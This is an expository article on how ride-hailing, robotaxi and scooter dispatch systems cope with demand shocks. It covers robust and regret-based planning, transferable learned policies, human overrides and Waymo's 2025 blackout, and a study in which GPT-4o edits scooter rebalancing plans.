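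Robust planning gives up much less average profit when the ambiguity set is small. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Online Learning* (2026) compares robust and ordinary planning on daily bicycle rentals, learning from January to September 2012 and measuring profit on demand from October to December. By the end of learning, the robust plan's average profit was only 2.4 per cent lower (0.485 against 0.497 on the paper's scale), though the gap had reached 18.4 per cent at one point. Its worst-case profit was higher than the ordinary plan's from the thirteenth day onwards. The worst case covered only distributions close to the autumn data, so these results are evidence of protection only against modest changes in demand.

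Widening the set does not always change the plan, because the worst case depends on what the objective includes. Suppose demand collapses to 16 trips in A and 4 in B. The fleet of 100 can serve all of them from either placement. If the operator counts only unserved trips, a collapse is never the worst case, so adding it to the set does not change the plan. In the spring of 2020, drivers bore much of the harm, but the objectives in these three fleet studies do not include driver earnings.

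In long-term planning, low demand can be the main danger. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026), on the design of driverless taxi networks, considers a range of possible demand for each journey. Its robust version replaces each demand figure with the lowest in its range. An operator who included a fall like New York's in these ranges would design a network for about a fifth of its normal market, possibly for many years.

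### Cheaper kinds of caution

One reply is to keep the set small in calm periods and let it widen when forecasts start to fail. *ARTEMIS* (2026), a paper on forecasting financial markets, uses a simple version:

$$\text{interval}=\text{forecast}\ \pm\ \text{the } (1-\alpha)\text{ quantile of the last } W \text{ errors}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$ and a window of 20 days, the half-width is the 18th smallest of the last 20 errors. Suppose a zone's errors are normally below 10 trips but jump to 60 in a shock. After two bad days, the 18th smallest is still a normal error, so the interval remains narrow. After the third, the half-width rises to 60, which protects the optimiser from the fourth day. If the forecaster recovers after five bad days, the interval stays wide for another 18 days. The set is too small at the start of the shock and too large after it. Using hourly errors would shorten both delays.

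*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (2021) tests a related method on county vote totals from the 2020 US presidential election. Counties did not report in random order, so the data drifted through the night. As reporting moved between time zones, the share of results inside the fixed intervals fell well below the 90 per cent target, while the share inside the adaptive ones stayed close to it. However, the target is an average over many outcomes, so a platform can meet it over a year even if most of the misses fall in the first week of a lockdown. Very wide intervals are also of little use to an optimiser, as with the Chicago forecasts in lockdown.

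Planning with a few explicit scenarios avoids treating every demand level in a wide range as equally urgent. *Driver guidance and rebalancing in ride hailing systems* describes a neural network that learns the distribution of rider demand and passes it to a two-stage stochastic programme. The programme finds an initial decision that does well on average over many possible outcomes, taking into account that a second decision can be made once demand is known.

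However, averaging over scenarios can leave a rare one with no effect on the plan. In the two-zone example, suppose A has either 80 trips or 40. The plan with the fewest expected losses places 80 vehicles in A if the chance of 40 trips is below one half, and 40 vehicles if it is above. A lockdown scenario with a 10 per cent chance would therefore not change the plan. The operator can still prepare a plan for it in advance and bring that plan in by raising the scenario's probability when news arrives. The French electricity researchers did something similar when they used Italy's lockdown pattern for the first days of France's lockdown.

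The third reply is to limit regret instead of cost. Regret here is the number of extra trips a single decision loses compared with the best decision for the same demand. Suppose again that A can have 40 to 90 trips and B can independently have 10 to 60. When demand totals 150 trips, every plan that puts 40 to 90 vehicles in A loses 50 trips, but so does the best possible plan, so the regret is zero. The largest regret comes from misplaced vehicles. With 80 vehicles in A, the largest regret is 40 trips, which occurs when A has 40 trips and B has 60. Putting 65 vehicles in A reduces the largest regret to 25, the lowest possible. Regret can therefore be used to choose between plans that have the same worst-case cost, without a condition on total demand.

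An operator can also set a limit on regret and choose the plan within that limit that loses the fewest trips if the forecast is right. With a limit of 30 trips, the platform can place 70 vehicles in A and lose 10 trips instead of 15 when the forecast is right. In this example, raising the limit by one trip saves one trip when the forecast is right, up to a limit of 40, where the plan matches the forecast. The limit protects only against demand inside the chosen range. A platform could set a higher limit in calm months and lower it when a detector raises an alarm or the news is bad, so that it gives up trips for caution mainly when a shock is more likely.

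## Learning what stays the same across places and conditions

Robust planning protects a platform only against changes listed in advance. Another approach is to learn from many places or periods what a shock does not change, such as which roads drivers avoid or how idle vehicles should follow requests.

### What to share

A single policy fits an uneven recovery badly. If demand has returned to 40 per cent of its old level downtown and 80 per cent in the suburbs, a policy fitted to both together will be fitted to about 60 per cent, which is too high for downtown and too low for the suburbs.

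Separate policies run short of data instead. A ten-day average for a zone with two requests a day varies by about 22 per cent by chance. Pooling the zone with 19 similar ones cuts this to 5 per cent. Pooling gives the better estimate unless the zone's true recovery differs from the pool's by more than about 22 per cent. After 40 days the zone's own count is less noisy, and this threshold falls to about 11 per cent. A platform should therefore pool more data in the first weeks after a shock than later.

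Several methods share one part of the problem and leave the rest to each place:

| Method | What places or periods share | What each one gets for itself |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium inverse reinforcement learning | Drivers' preferences | Where drivers go, given local demand |
| Context-conditioned policy | A rule that takes conditions as inputs | The values of those inputs |
| Meta-reinforcement learning | A way of adapting | The adaptation, from a little new data |
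| Mixture of experts | A set of specialised networks | The choice of which to use |
| Randomised training | A policy trained on many simulated shocks | Nothing, unless the policy also takes conditions as inputs |

### Drivers' preferences in Yokohama

*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward and looks for the behaviour that earns the most of it. *Equilibrium Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Ride-hailing Vehicle Network* (Oda, 2021) applied this method to taxis searching for street hails in Yokohama, Japan. The routes drivers took in 2019 reflect both their preferences and where the riders were. If the method can separate the two, an operator can keep the preferences and substitute new demand.

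Other taxis complicate the search, because a driver is less likely to find a rider on a road that many empty taxis use. Suppose $\lambda$ riders an hour come to a road, $\mu$ empty taxis an hour pass along it, and waiting riders give up at an hourly rate of $\sigma$. The chance that a passing taxi finds a rider is

$$\rho=1-\exp\Big(-\frac{\lambda}{\mu+\sigma}\Big).$$

If two riders arrive an hour and each waits 15 minutes on average before giving up ($\sigma = 4$), the chance is 18 per cent when six taxis pass an hour and under 10 per cent when 16 do.

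The algorithm finds an equilibrium among the drivers in four steps:

1. guess how many empty taxis use each road;
2. calculate the chance of a pickup on each road;
3. find the best way for one driver to search, given those chances;
4. work out the traffic if every driver searched that way, and move the guess part of the way towards it.

It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the traffic stops changing. To learn drivers' preferences, an outer loop adjusts the penalty they attach to each road and turn until the equilibrium traffic matches the real traffic.

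Oda learned the costs from 12 weeks of weekday data starting in July 2019, on a map of 10,765 road segments. He then kept these costs fixed and recomputed the equilibrium under the conditions of two later periods: eight weeks from mid-December 2019, and four weeks from 1 April 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand sharply. The error is the gap between predicted and actual empty-taxi traffic on every road, weighted by road length, as a share of all such traffic.

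| | Dec 2019 | April 2020 | April 2020, without demand in one ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned preferences, new equilibrium | 22% | 33% | 39% |
| Copy of drivers' turns in summer 2019 | 23% | 35% | 81% |
| Travel time as the only cost, new equilibrium | 94% | 108% | 108% |
| Travel time as the only cost, old taxi traffic | 287% | 238% | 232% |
| Drivers' turns in the test period itself | 10% | 12% | 16% |

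The last row is presumably close to the lowest error such a model could reach. In the real pandemic data, the new method hardly improved on copying 2019 drivers, so most of what carried over was probably habit.

The artificial test separates the two much better, because the copied drivers kept searching a ward with no riders. But Oda created that test by deleting the ward's recorded trips. If the ward had really emptied, its taxis would have crowded into the neighbouring wards, and the edited data cannot show whether the model would have predicted that.

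The method works after a shock only if drivers still weigh roads and turns as they did before. The costs depend partly on how often drivers used each road in the spring of 2019, so some of the learned "preference" may reflect old demand. The model also treats all drivers as identical and takes the number of taxis as given. It assumes that drivers know average conditions from experience, but in the first weeks of a collapse that experience comes from the old market.

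Fear of infection could break the main assumption, which is that drivers' costs stay the same. Oda mentions the danger of a road among the costs drivers may consider, but data from 2019 contain nothing about COVID-19. Suppose a driver near a hospital finds a passenger in 10 minutes, and a driver elsewhere needs 15. With the old costs, the model predicts that taxis will move towards the hospital until both searches take equally long. If real drivers would rather search for five more minutes than carry passengers from a hospital, none of them will move. An operator who relied on the model would see no need to offer a bonus there, and patients would keep waiting.

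Fear also kept drivers at home, and the model can account for this only if someone supplies the new number of taxis. With that number and the right costs, it could be useful in a recovery. It computes an equilibrium in a few seconds, and Oda used it to compare fleet sizes for each half-hour. A city could have used the model to check a bonus like Shenzhen's before paying it.

### Policies that take conditions as inputs

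In reinforcement learning, a *context* is a set of conditions, such as fleet size or traffic speed, that affects how the environment works. *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes a policy $\pi(s)$, which receives only the state, from a policy $\pi(s,c)$, which also receives the context $c$. Both can be trained on many contexts, but only $\pi(s,c)$ can distinguish them directly.

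In the earlier example of 100 vehicles and two zones, suppose zone A has 40 trips on half of all days and 80 on the rest, with the remaining trips in zone B. A policy that cannot tell the two kinds of day apart loses at least 20 trips a day on average, wherever it puts the vehicles. A policy that receives a reliable signal of the day's demand need not lose any.

Zhao and colleagues built such a policy for shared rides. It has a library of scoring rules, such as matching the nearest vehicle or avoiding detours, and a *combiner* that blends up to three of them for each vehicle. The combiner's inputs include fleet size, vehicle speed, current requests and the passengers on board. A language model wrote the rules and the combiner as ordinary code during training, so the live system does not need a language model.

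The new system was tested on Manhattan trips from April 2026 against policies trained with exactly 1,000 vehicles. Those policies do not rebalance, so the fairest comparison is with the new system's rebalancing switched off. In that comparison, it earned 5 per cent more reward than the best of them with 1,000 vehicles, and its lead averaged 30 per cent across fleets of 200 to 1,500 vehicles. It assigned slightly fewer requests in both cases, and a large part of the gain seems to come from much shorter detours.

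### Learning to adapt to a new city

A context-conditioned policy depends on someone choosing the right inputs. *Meta-reinforcement learning* trains a policy on many tasks so that it can work out what matters in a new one from a little experience. The training objective counts performance over the policy's whole time on each task, including the early mistakes, so it favours policies that adapt quickly.

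Gammelli, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *Graph Meta-Reinforcement Learning for Transferable Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand*, treated controlling a fleet of driverless vehicles in each city as a separate task. In training, the policy spent ten simulated runs in one city before moving to another. Its network has a memory that takes in each action and the resulting profit. The memory carries over between the ten runs and resets before the next city. In a new city, the policy adapts through this memory while the network's weights stay fixed.

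Because cities also differ in their maps, the policy uses a *graph neural network*, which applies the same small calculation to every area and its neighbours, however many areas there are. The network sets each area's share of the idle vehicles, and an optimiser finds the cheapest moves. Using the same calculation for every area also helps within one city. On a map of New York with 16 areas, *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* reports that a graph policy earned 4.3 per cent less than a planner with perfect foresight. A standard network earned 14.6 per cent less than the planner, about the same as spreading vehicles evenly.

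Gammelli and colleagues trained a policy on areas of Washington, Chicago, Manhattan, Porto, Rome and Shenzhen, then tested it in San Francisco, Brooklyn and another part of Shenzhen. After ten runs in each, its profit was 4.3, 1.8 and 5.6 per cent below that of perfect foresight. Separate policies, each trained on a single test area, did about as well but needed roughly 10,000 runs. San Francisco was the only new city, since the Brooklyn and Shenzhen tests used the same evening or morning as training areas elsewhere in New York and Shenzhen.

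In Brooklyn they also simulated a sudden crowd at a stadium, a change in fares, and a traffic jam around an airport. These are the profits in thousands of dollars:

| | Ordinary evening | Stadium crowd | New fares | Traffic jam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicles spread evenly | 49.6 | 43.8 | 139.2 | 22.5 |
| Trained on other areas, used unchanged | 46.4 | 38.8 | 129.8 | 22.3 |
| Meta-trained on other areas | 56.2 | 49.8 | 200.2 | 27.5 |
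| Trained on Brooklyn alone | 56.4 | 24.7 | 177.0 | 3.3 |
| Planner with an imperfect forecast | 56.5 | 47.5 | 199.0 | 30.2 |
| Planner with perfect foresight | 57.2 | 57.5 | 210.2 | 36.2 |

The policy trained only on Brooklyn did extremely well on an ordinary evening but worse than an even spread in the crowd and the jam. The single policy for all areas never beat an even spread, as one would expect from the poor fit that pooling everything produces. Meta-training avoided both problems, though the planner did better in the jam because it could observe current travel times and keep replanning.

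Gammelli and colleagues also found that, as a run went on, the meta-trained policy's placement of vehicles came to match the pattern of requests closely, with a similarity of about 0.9, where 1 is a perfect match. The unchanged policy reached about 0.6. The meta-trained policy had no demand forecast, so it had in effect learned to estimate demand from experience.

### Specialists for different hours

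A *mixture of experts* is a network made up of several smaller networks, called experts, and a router that chooses which to use. *RAST-MoE-RL* (Tang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applied one to delayed matching. Like DiDi's ALIGN-HOLD, the policy can hold riders in case a better match appears, but it decides for a whole zone at once.

The router receives a summary $h$ of riders, drivers and arrival rates across the city. It gives each of 16 experts a score $g_e(h)$, keeps the set $K$ of the four highest, and combines their outputs $f_e(h)$:

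$$\sum_{e\in K}\frac{\exp g_e(h)}{\sum_{j\in K}\exp g_j(h)}\,f_e(h).$$

They trained and tested it on different parts of San Francisco's 2019 ride-hailing data. The last column shows how much longer pickups took after simulated accidents slowed some routes.

| | Wait for a match (s) | Pickup (s) | Added by accidents (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts, 12 million parameters | 182 | 523 | 43 |
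| Single Transformer network, 12 million | 201 | 569 | – |
| Single Transformer network, 48 million | 192 | 545 | 81 |
| Matching at once | 212 | 825 | – |
| Matching every 20 seconds | 201 | 842 | – |

The mixture cut the total wait by about 8 per cent compared with a single network of the same size, and did slightly better than one four times as large. A single network has to fit quiet and busy hours with the same parameters. In the mixture, three experts were active all day, another mainly at the start of the evening peak, and two mainly at midday and late at night. Performance fell when the researchers switched off the rarely used experts, so those experts had learned something useful about uncommon conditions.

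### Training on simulated shocks

A designer can also create conditions that the records lack. In *randomised training*, the simulator draws new conditions for each run, and the policy learns to do well on average:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{c\sim p}\big[R(\pi,c)\big].$$

Here $p$ is the designer's chosen distribution of conditions and $R$ is the total reward. Robust training would use the reward under the worst conditions in a set instead of the average reward.

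A lockdown that appears in one run out of a thousand will barely affect the policy, but the designer can make it appear in one out of five. This does little harm to performance on ordinary days if the policy receives the context, because it can then behave differently in a lockdown. A policy without the context has to compromise between lockdowns and ordinary days. In *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks for Contextual RL under Discontinuous Shifts* (2026), a randomised policy without context failed when the training conditions did not overlap in how the environment responded.

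Zhao and colleagues randomised fleet size, speed and capacity, but took demand from one recorded week. A designer preparing for a shock like the 2020 pandemic could also simulate demand falling to a fifth of its usual level, pickups moving from offices to homes, and drivers leaving a few weeks later.

But adding more random runs will not help the policy learn about behaviour that the simulator leaves out, such as drivers logging off because of low pay or fear.

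### A city in a state that no training city was in

The policy that saw 40 or 80 trips in zone A could have learned to place as many vehicles there as the signal predicts trips, or to place 40 on quiet days and 80 on busy ones. Both rules are perfect in training, so we could not tell from the training results which one the policy had learned. If A then falls to 10 trips and B rises to 90, the first rule still loses no trips, while the second leaves 40 vehicles in A and loses 30 trips in B.

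Tests therefore need to include conditions absent from training. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization with a SPARC* (2025), on racing unfamiliar vehicles with one policy, holds back a set of contexts for this purpose. In the *Dynamics-Aligned Shared Hypernetworks* experiments, a policy that simply took the context as an extra input performed poorly at extreme values outside the training range. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) extends the range by assuming that small changes in context have roughly proportional effects, but this assumption mainly helps with contexts close to those used in training.

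Most of the fleet tests stayed within the range seen in training. Zhao and colleagues trained their policy on fleets at least as varied as those in the test. *Atomic Proximal Policy Optimization for Electric Robo-Taxi Dispatch and Charger Allocation* (2025) reports that a policy trained on July demand still did well in June, August and September, but those months are only a mild change from July.

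Gammelli and colleagues' training areas had between 0.9 and 8.1 requests per vehicle per hour, and their test areas had between 2.1 and 3.7. If Brooklyn had kept the same fleet but lost 81 per cent of its requests, as New York's app services did by April 2020, its rate would have fallen to 0.4, less than half the lowest rate in training. Every area's data came from a busy hour between 2008 and 2019, so no training city was in anything like a lockdown.

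*Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale* provides the most direct test of a quiet market, using a detailed traffic simulation of Luxembourg. Compared with a planner with perfect foresight, a policy trained on the afternoon peak earned 2.3 per cent less in that period, 4.9 per cent less in the morning rush, and up to 18 per cent less between midnight and 2 am, when there were few requests and the fleet was small. This policy was not meta-trained, so a meta-trained one might have done better. Adding night and morning data to the training reduced the night gap to 5.8 per cent. Before a shock, however, training can include the new conditions only if a simulator can produce them.

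Data from nights can partly substitute for data from a lockdown, since every city has some low demand at night. But a lockdown also changes where and when people travel.

Another problem with a mixture of experts is that its router always picks four experts, with weights that add up to 1. It would do this in a lockdown even if none of them suited the conditions. Tang, Cui and colleagues chose data from 2019 because later demand had not fully recovered, so their experts never trained on the weaker market.

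Oda's method seems most likely to work outside the previous range of demand, because it recalculates where drivers go instead of relying on their past movements. It is vulnerable to changes in the drivers themselves.

A platform that operates in many cities could add real data to its training once demand collapsed in one of them. Demand collapsed in Shenzhen weeks before it did in New York, so a company with data from Shenzhen could have used it as another training city. That would not have helped Shenzhen, and some of what the policy learned there, such as keeping vehicles near the airport, would have been wrong for New York. A meta-trained policy could in principle detect the drop in riders and move the vehicles within a few runs, but Gammelli and colleagues did not test theirs on a collapse in demand.

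## Human overrides and fallback rules

If a policy meets conditions unlike any in its training data, the operator can restrict or override it. The operator can *freeze* the policy, leaving it in charge but stopping all retraining, or *cap* its actions, for example by limiting how far idle vehicles may move or how much weight the learned values get. The operator can also go back to a simple rule or have staff set some values by hand.

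The earlier example of an outdated value table shows the difference. Trip A pays \$12 and ends downtown, and Trip B pays \$18 and ends in a residential area. After the shock, Trip B is worth \$26 more than Trip A, but the old table still ranks Trip A higher.

| Response | Score of Trip A | Score of Trip B | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the policy | 17 | 13 | A |
| Halve the weight on changes in value | 14.5 | 15.5 | B |
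| Match on fares alone | 12 | 18 | B |
| Set the downtown value to \$100 by hand | −33 | 13 | B |

Freezing the table doesn't help here because its values are already wrong. Freezing makes more sense in a short disruption, when it stops the system from learning from a few unusual days. Staff can set the downtown value by hand using a rough guess, since any value below \$146 leads to the right trip, but they have to know that downtown is the problem.

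### Corrections by hand in 2020

Many of the documented corrections from 2020 come from retail and delivery. *A.I. algorithms had to change when COVID-19 changed consumer behavior* (Pressman, 2020) describes one at the clothing retailer Stitch Fix, where software recommends clothes to thousands of human stylists. Sales of leggings and similar clothes rose by 350 per cent in one quarter, but the software missed the change, so the stylists had to work out for themselves what customers wanted. They could do this immediately because they already made the final choice of clothes.

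Other companies corrected only the part that had failed. *How Consumers' Weird Pandemic Buying Behavior Is Messing Up AI Models* (Heaven, 2020) reports that engineers at Featurespace, which detects card fraud, had to adjust only for a surge in purchases of garden equipment and power tools. Most other spending followed people's old habits at a reduced level, so the system still handled it well. Phrasee, whose software writes marketing emails, banned phrases such as "going viral". Instacart also made a targeted correction when it shortened its training window.

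When empty roads made deliveries faster than DoorDash's software predicted, staff at the food delivery company cut the training data for delivery times from three months to between two days and two weeks, an executive told Fortune (2021). Another DoorDash model forecasts demand in each region every half hour to estimate how many couriers are needed. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) reports that this model badly underpredicted demand when restrictions began, then recovered without retraining.

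DoorDash retrained its demand model anyway. Contrary to staff expectations, forecasts did not improve when the model used less data from before the pandemic or less from its volatile first weeks, and some versions made them worse. Extending the data from eight weeks to a full year did help. With this and other changes, the new model's forecasts were in the target range 95 per cent of the time in a three-week test, compared with 67 per cent for the old one. The difference between the two models may be because the demand model, like the Chicago ride-hailing forecaster, already took recent demand as an input.

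Airbnb tried marking the pandemic period by hand so that its model of how far ahead guests book would treat those months as an exception. Katz explains in *What COVID did to our forecasting models* that the marks fitted past data well but forecast poorly, because each lockdown, reopening and new variant changed bookings differently. Airbnb compared three versions of the model on data from July 2020 to March 2021. Their 80 per cent prediction intervals contained 54 per cent of outcomes with no correction, 71 per cent with the marks, and 80 per cent when the model learned the direction and speed of the shift. The learned version needed several months of data after the shock, so of the two corrections, only the one made by hand was available in March 2020.

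Hollister recommended a similar order of steps in *Here's how to check in on your AI system*, a May 2020 World Economic Forum article that gives Hollister's own advice, not the Forum's official position. Companies should first increase human oversight, and people might have to lead for a while. Someone who knows the business should check whether the training data still apply and whether something the model ignores has become important. Retraining or redesign comes later, and may not be worth the cost if conditions will soon change again. Hollister doubted, for example, that the sudden changes in shopping would last long enough to justify rebuilding inventory systems.

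### When the fallback runs out of people

A plan that relies on human judgement works only if enough people are available. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, did not have enough during a blackout in San Francisco on 20 December 2025.

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Sometimes a car also sends a remote employee a request to confirm that it is safe to go, and waits for the answer. The power company said the main outage began at 1:09 pm, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025), and about 130,000 customers lost power. In a filing to California's regulator, Waymo (2026) says its cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level, and answers began to take longer. Some cars stood still at junctions while they waited, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended the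 service at about 5:55 pm and resumed it the next day.

The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But the filing also records 1,593 stops of two minutes or more among the 829 cars in the area between noon and 11 pm. In more than 96 per cent of those stops, the car drove on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. The city's transportation authority, SFCTA, says more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that is probably the number of stops, since Waymo had only 829 cars there.

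People had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases. SFCTA also reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout. Waymo told the regulator in January that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles a small number of times, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

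This shock was to demand for human help rather than rides, and it affected the cars' driving software rather than the dispatch software. But any fallback that depends on people can fail in the same way, as a simple queue shows.

Suppose staff can answer 100 requests an hour and normally receive 60. Requests then jump to 300 an hour for two hours, which leaves a backlog of 400. When requests return to 60 an hour, the backlog shrinks by only 40 an hour, so it takes ten hours to clear. If staff answer requests in order, a car that sends one at the end of the surge waits four hours.

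| Response to the surge | Largest backlog | Time to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 10 hours |
| Pause the service after two hours, ending new requests | 400 | 4 hours |
| Pause the service after half an hour | 100 | 1 hour |
| Have twice as many staff throughout | 200 | 1.4 hours |
| Have cars ask half as often throughout | 100 | 1.4 hours |

In a real fleet, a waiting car may send no further requests, which limits the backlog. But it can also block the cars behind it, which leads to new requests. Hundreds of cars stopping to ask for help at the same time can cause gridlock, even though stopping is a cautious choice for a single car.

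Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the failure was in how the operation was managed, not in the cars' software, and that Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as its cars had trouble. The table supports an early pause, but pausing at the first dark traffic signal would have cancelled hours of trips that the cars handled well. The jump in requests at 5 pm, almost an hour before the suspension, was the clearer warning.

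Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests. The company can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. The old confirmation rule dated from Waymo's early deployment, when it had fewer cars. In the example, halving the requests clears the backlog as quickly as doubling the staff.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026), so Waymo would need about 105 assistants to keep the same ratio. The ratio doesn't show how close the assistants are to their limit, which also depends on how often cars ask for help. Senator Markey's office asked seven companies how often that happens,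 and none disclosed the answer, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Later incidents suggest that fixing one cause leaves others. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed a tow. Waymo said it reduced its fleet before a storm on 18 November, then paused the service at about 11 am, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*. Several cars still got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026). Reducing the fleet early leaves fewer cars to rescue but doesn't help those still on the road.

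A fix can also make another weakness more important. One of the November recalls concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. In a blackout, police direct traffic at many junctions, so a car that crosses dark signals with fewer checks has to recognise an officer reliably.

A ride-hailing platform would reach a similar limit if its staff set zone values by hand. If each of 200 zones took five minutes of work every hour, the platform would need 17 people working at once.

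### A language model that edits the plan

Tan, Yan and Yang (2026) note in *Bridging Policy and Real-World Dynamics* that operators of shared scooters and bicycles rarely correct their systems by hand, partly because they lack the staff. The paper's system, AMPLIFY, uses a language model to make the corrections.

The model receives the policy's original rebalancing plan, the scooters' locations, the demand forecast and a plain-language description of the emergency, such as a report that a crowd is forming near a stadium. Without retraining the policy, it may change how many scooters move between each pair of areas in the next rebalancing, but it must keep the total number of scooters the same. It then checks and revises its changes up to ten times.

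Tan and colleagues tested this in a simulation of Chicago with 77 areas, using scooter trips from summer 2022 and rebalancing every 12 hours. The language model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. These are the average shares of demand served:

| | Demand up 20% | Demand doubled | 5% fewer scooters | 20% fewer scooters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple rule, using past shares of demand | 84.1% | 61.5% | 81.1% | 57.0% |
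| Optimiser (a genetic algorithm) | 87.9% | 70.5% | 86.0% | 76.4% |
| Learned policy | 93.8% | 80.7% | 91.6% | 80.0% |
| Language model alone | 91.7% | 90.9% | 84.6% | 79.9% |
| Learned policy, edited by the language model | 97.3% | 96.9% | 94.9% | 89.4% |

The edited plans did best throughout, and they spread scooters more fairly when the simulated regulator asked for that. Oddly, they coped better with doubled demand than with the loss of a fifth of the scooters, although doubling demand halves the number of scooters per rider and should strain the fleet far more. Tan and colleagues suggest that removing scooters at random made the plan harder to adapt. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because it averages across areas and may count quiet areas as much as busy ones.

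They also simulated 5 September 2022, when Labor Day and several festivals nearly doubled the usual number of Monday trips. The learned policy served 83.4 per cent of demand and the edited plan 92.9 per cent. However, the language model was given advance information about which areas would be busy, and the learned policy apparently was not. Staff could have given the policy the same information by raising its forecast for those areas. Without a test of that, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the language model and how much from the advance information.

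The edits can also go wrong. Without the self-checks, only 3 of 20 runs produced a usable plan. Some plans changed the total number of scooters or put a negative number in an area. With the checks, 17 of 20 were usable, and the system can fall back on the original plan for the other three. With demand up by half, edits by a weaker model, GPT-3.5, reduced the share served from 88.5 to 85.5 per cent.

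Newer models would probably make fewer of these errors, and ordinary code can reject a plan with the wrong total, but neither protects against a valid plan based on a false report of a crowd. The study didn't simulate a collapse in demand. Also, a system that rebalances every 12 hours leaves time for checks that are too slow for a matcher that runs every two seconds.

### Simple rule or learned policy

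A simple rule needs little data, and staff can predict what it will do. It can also be a cheap precaution. In the example with two trips, matching on fares alone loses \$4 if the shock hasn't happened, while keeping the old table loses \$26 if it has. The simple rule is the better choice if the chance that values have shifted this way exceeds 13 per cent. A change detector could help estimate that chance.

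The example favours the rule because the shock reverses the ranking of the two districts. In a Chengdu simulation where values changed less, using an outdated table still earned more than using fares alone. In the scooter study, the simple rule did much worse than the learned policy in every emergency. But on Labor Day in the Chicago ride-hailing simulation, a simple forecast-based rule beat the learned policy even with an outdated forecast. Whether a rule or the learned policy does better depends on how much conditions have changed and which rule the operator chooses.

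The choice of fallback rule also depends on the phase of the shock. Sébastien Martin, who helped build Lyft's learned matcher, told Kellogg Insight that sending the closest driver works badly when drivers are scarce. In the collapse of spring 2020, when many drivers were idle, a platform could have used that rule with little harm. In the driver shortage of 2021, the same rule could have led to "wild goose chases", in which drivers spend much of their time traveling to distant pickups. A fallback for a shortage would need at least batch matching and a limit on pickup distance.

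Staff also need practice. Martin asks how people can keep improving a system if they lose their sense of what it is doing, and anyone who had to take over from it in an emergency would face the same problem. Matthew Wansley, a law professor, and a coauthor have proposed that regulators make robotaxi companies join simulated emergencies. A dispatch team could also rehearse by running its fallback for a few hours in an ordinary week, which would measure what is lost by using it.

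Returning control to the learned policy needs as much care as overriding it. DoorDash split its prediction traffic evenly between the old and new demand models before deciding whether to switch completely. A matching system would instead need a switchback test, which alternates the whole system between the two policies over time. The operator should also record which trips took place under an override. Otherwise, if staff kept vehicles out of a district for a month, retraining on those records could produce a low demand estimate that keeps vehicles away and so appears to be correct.
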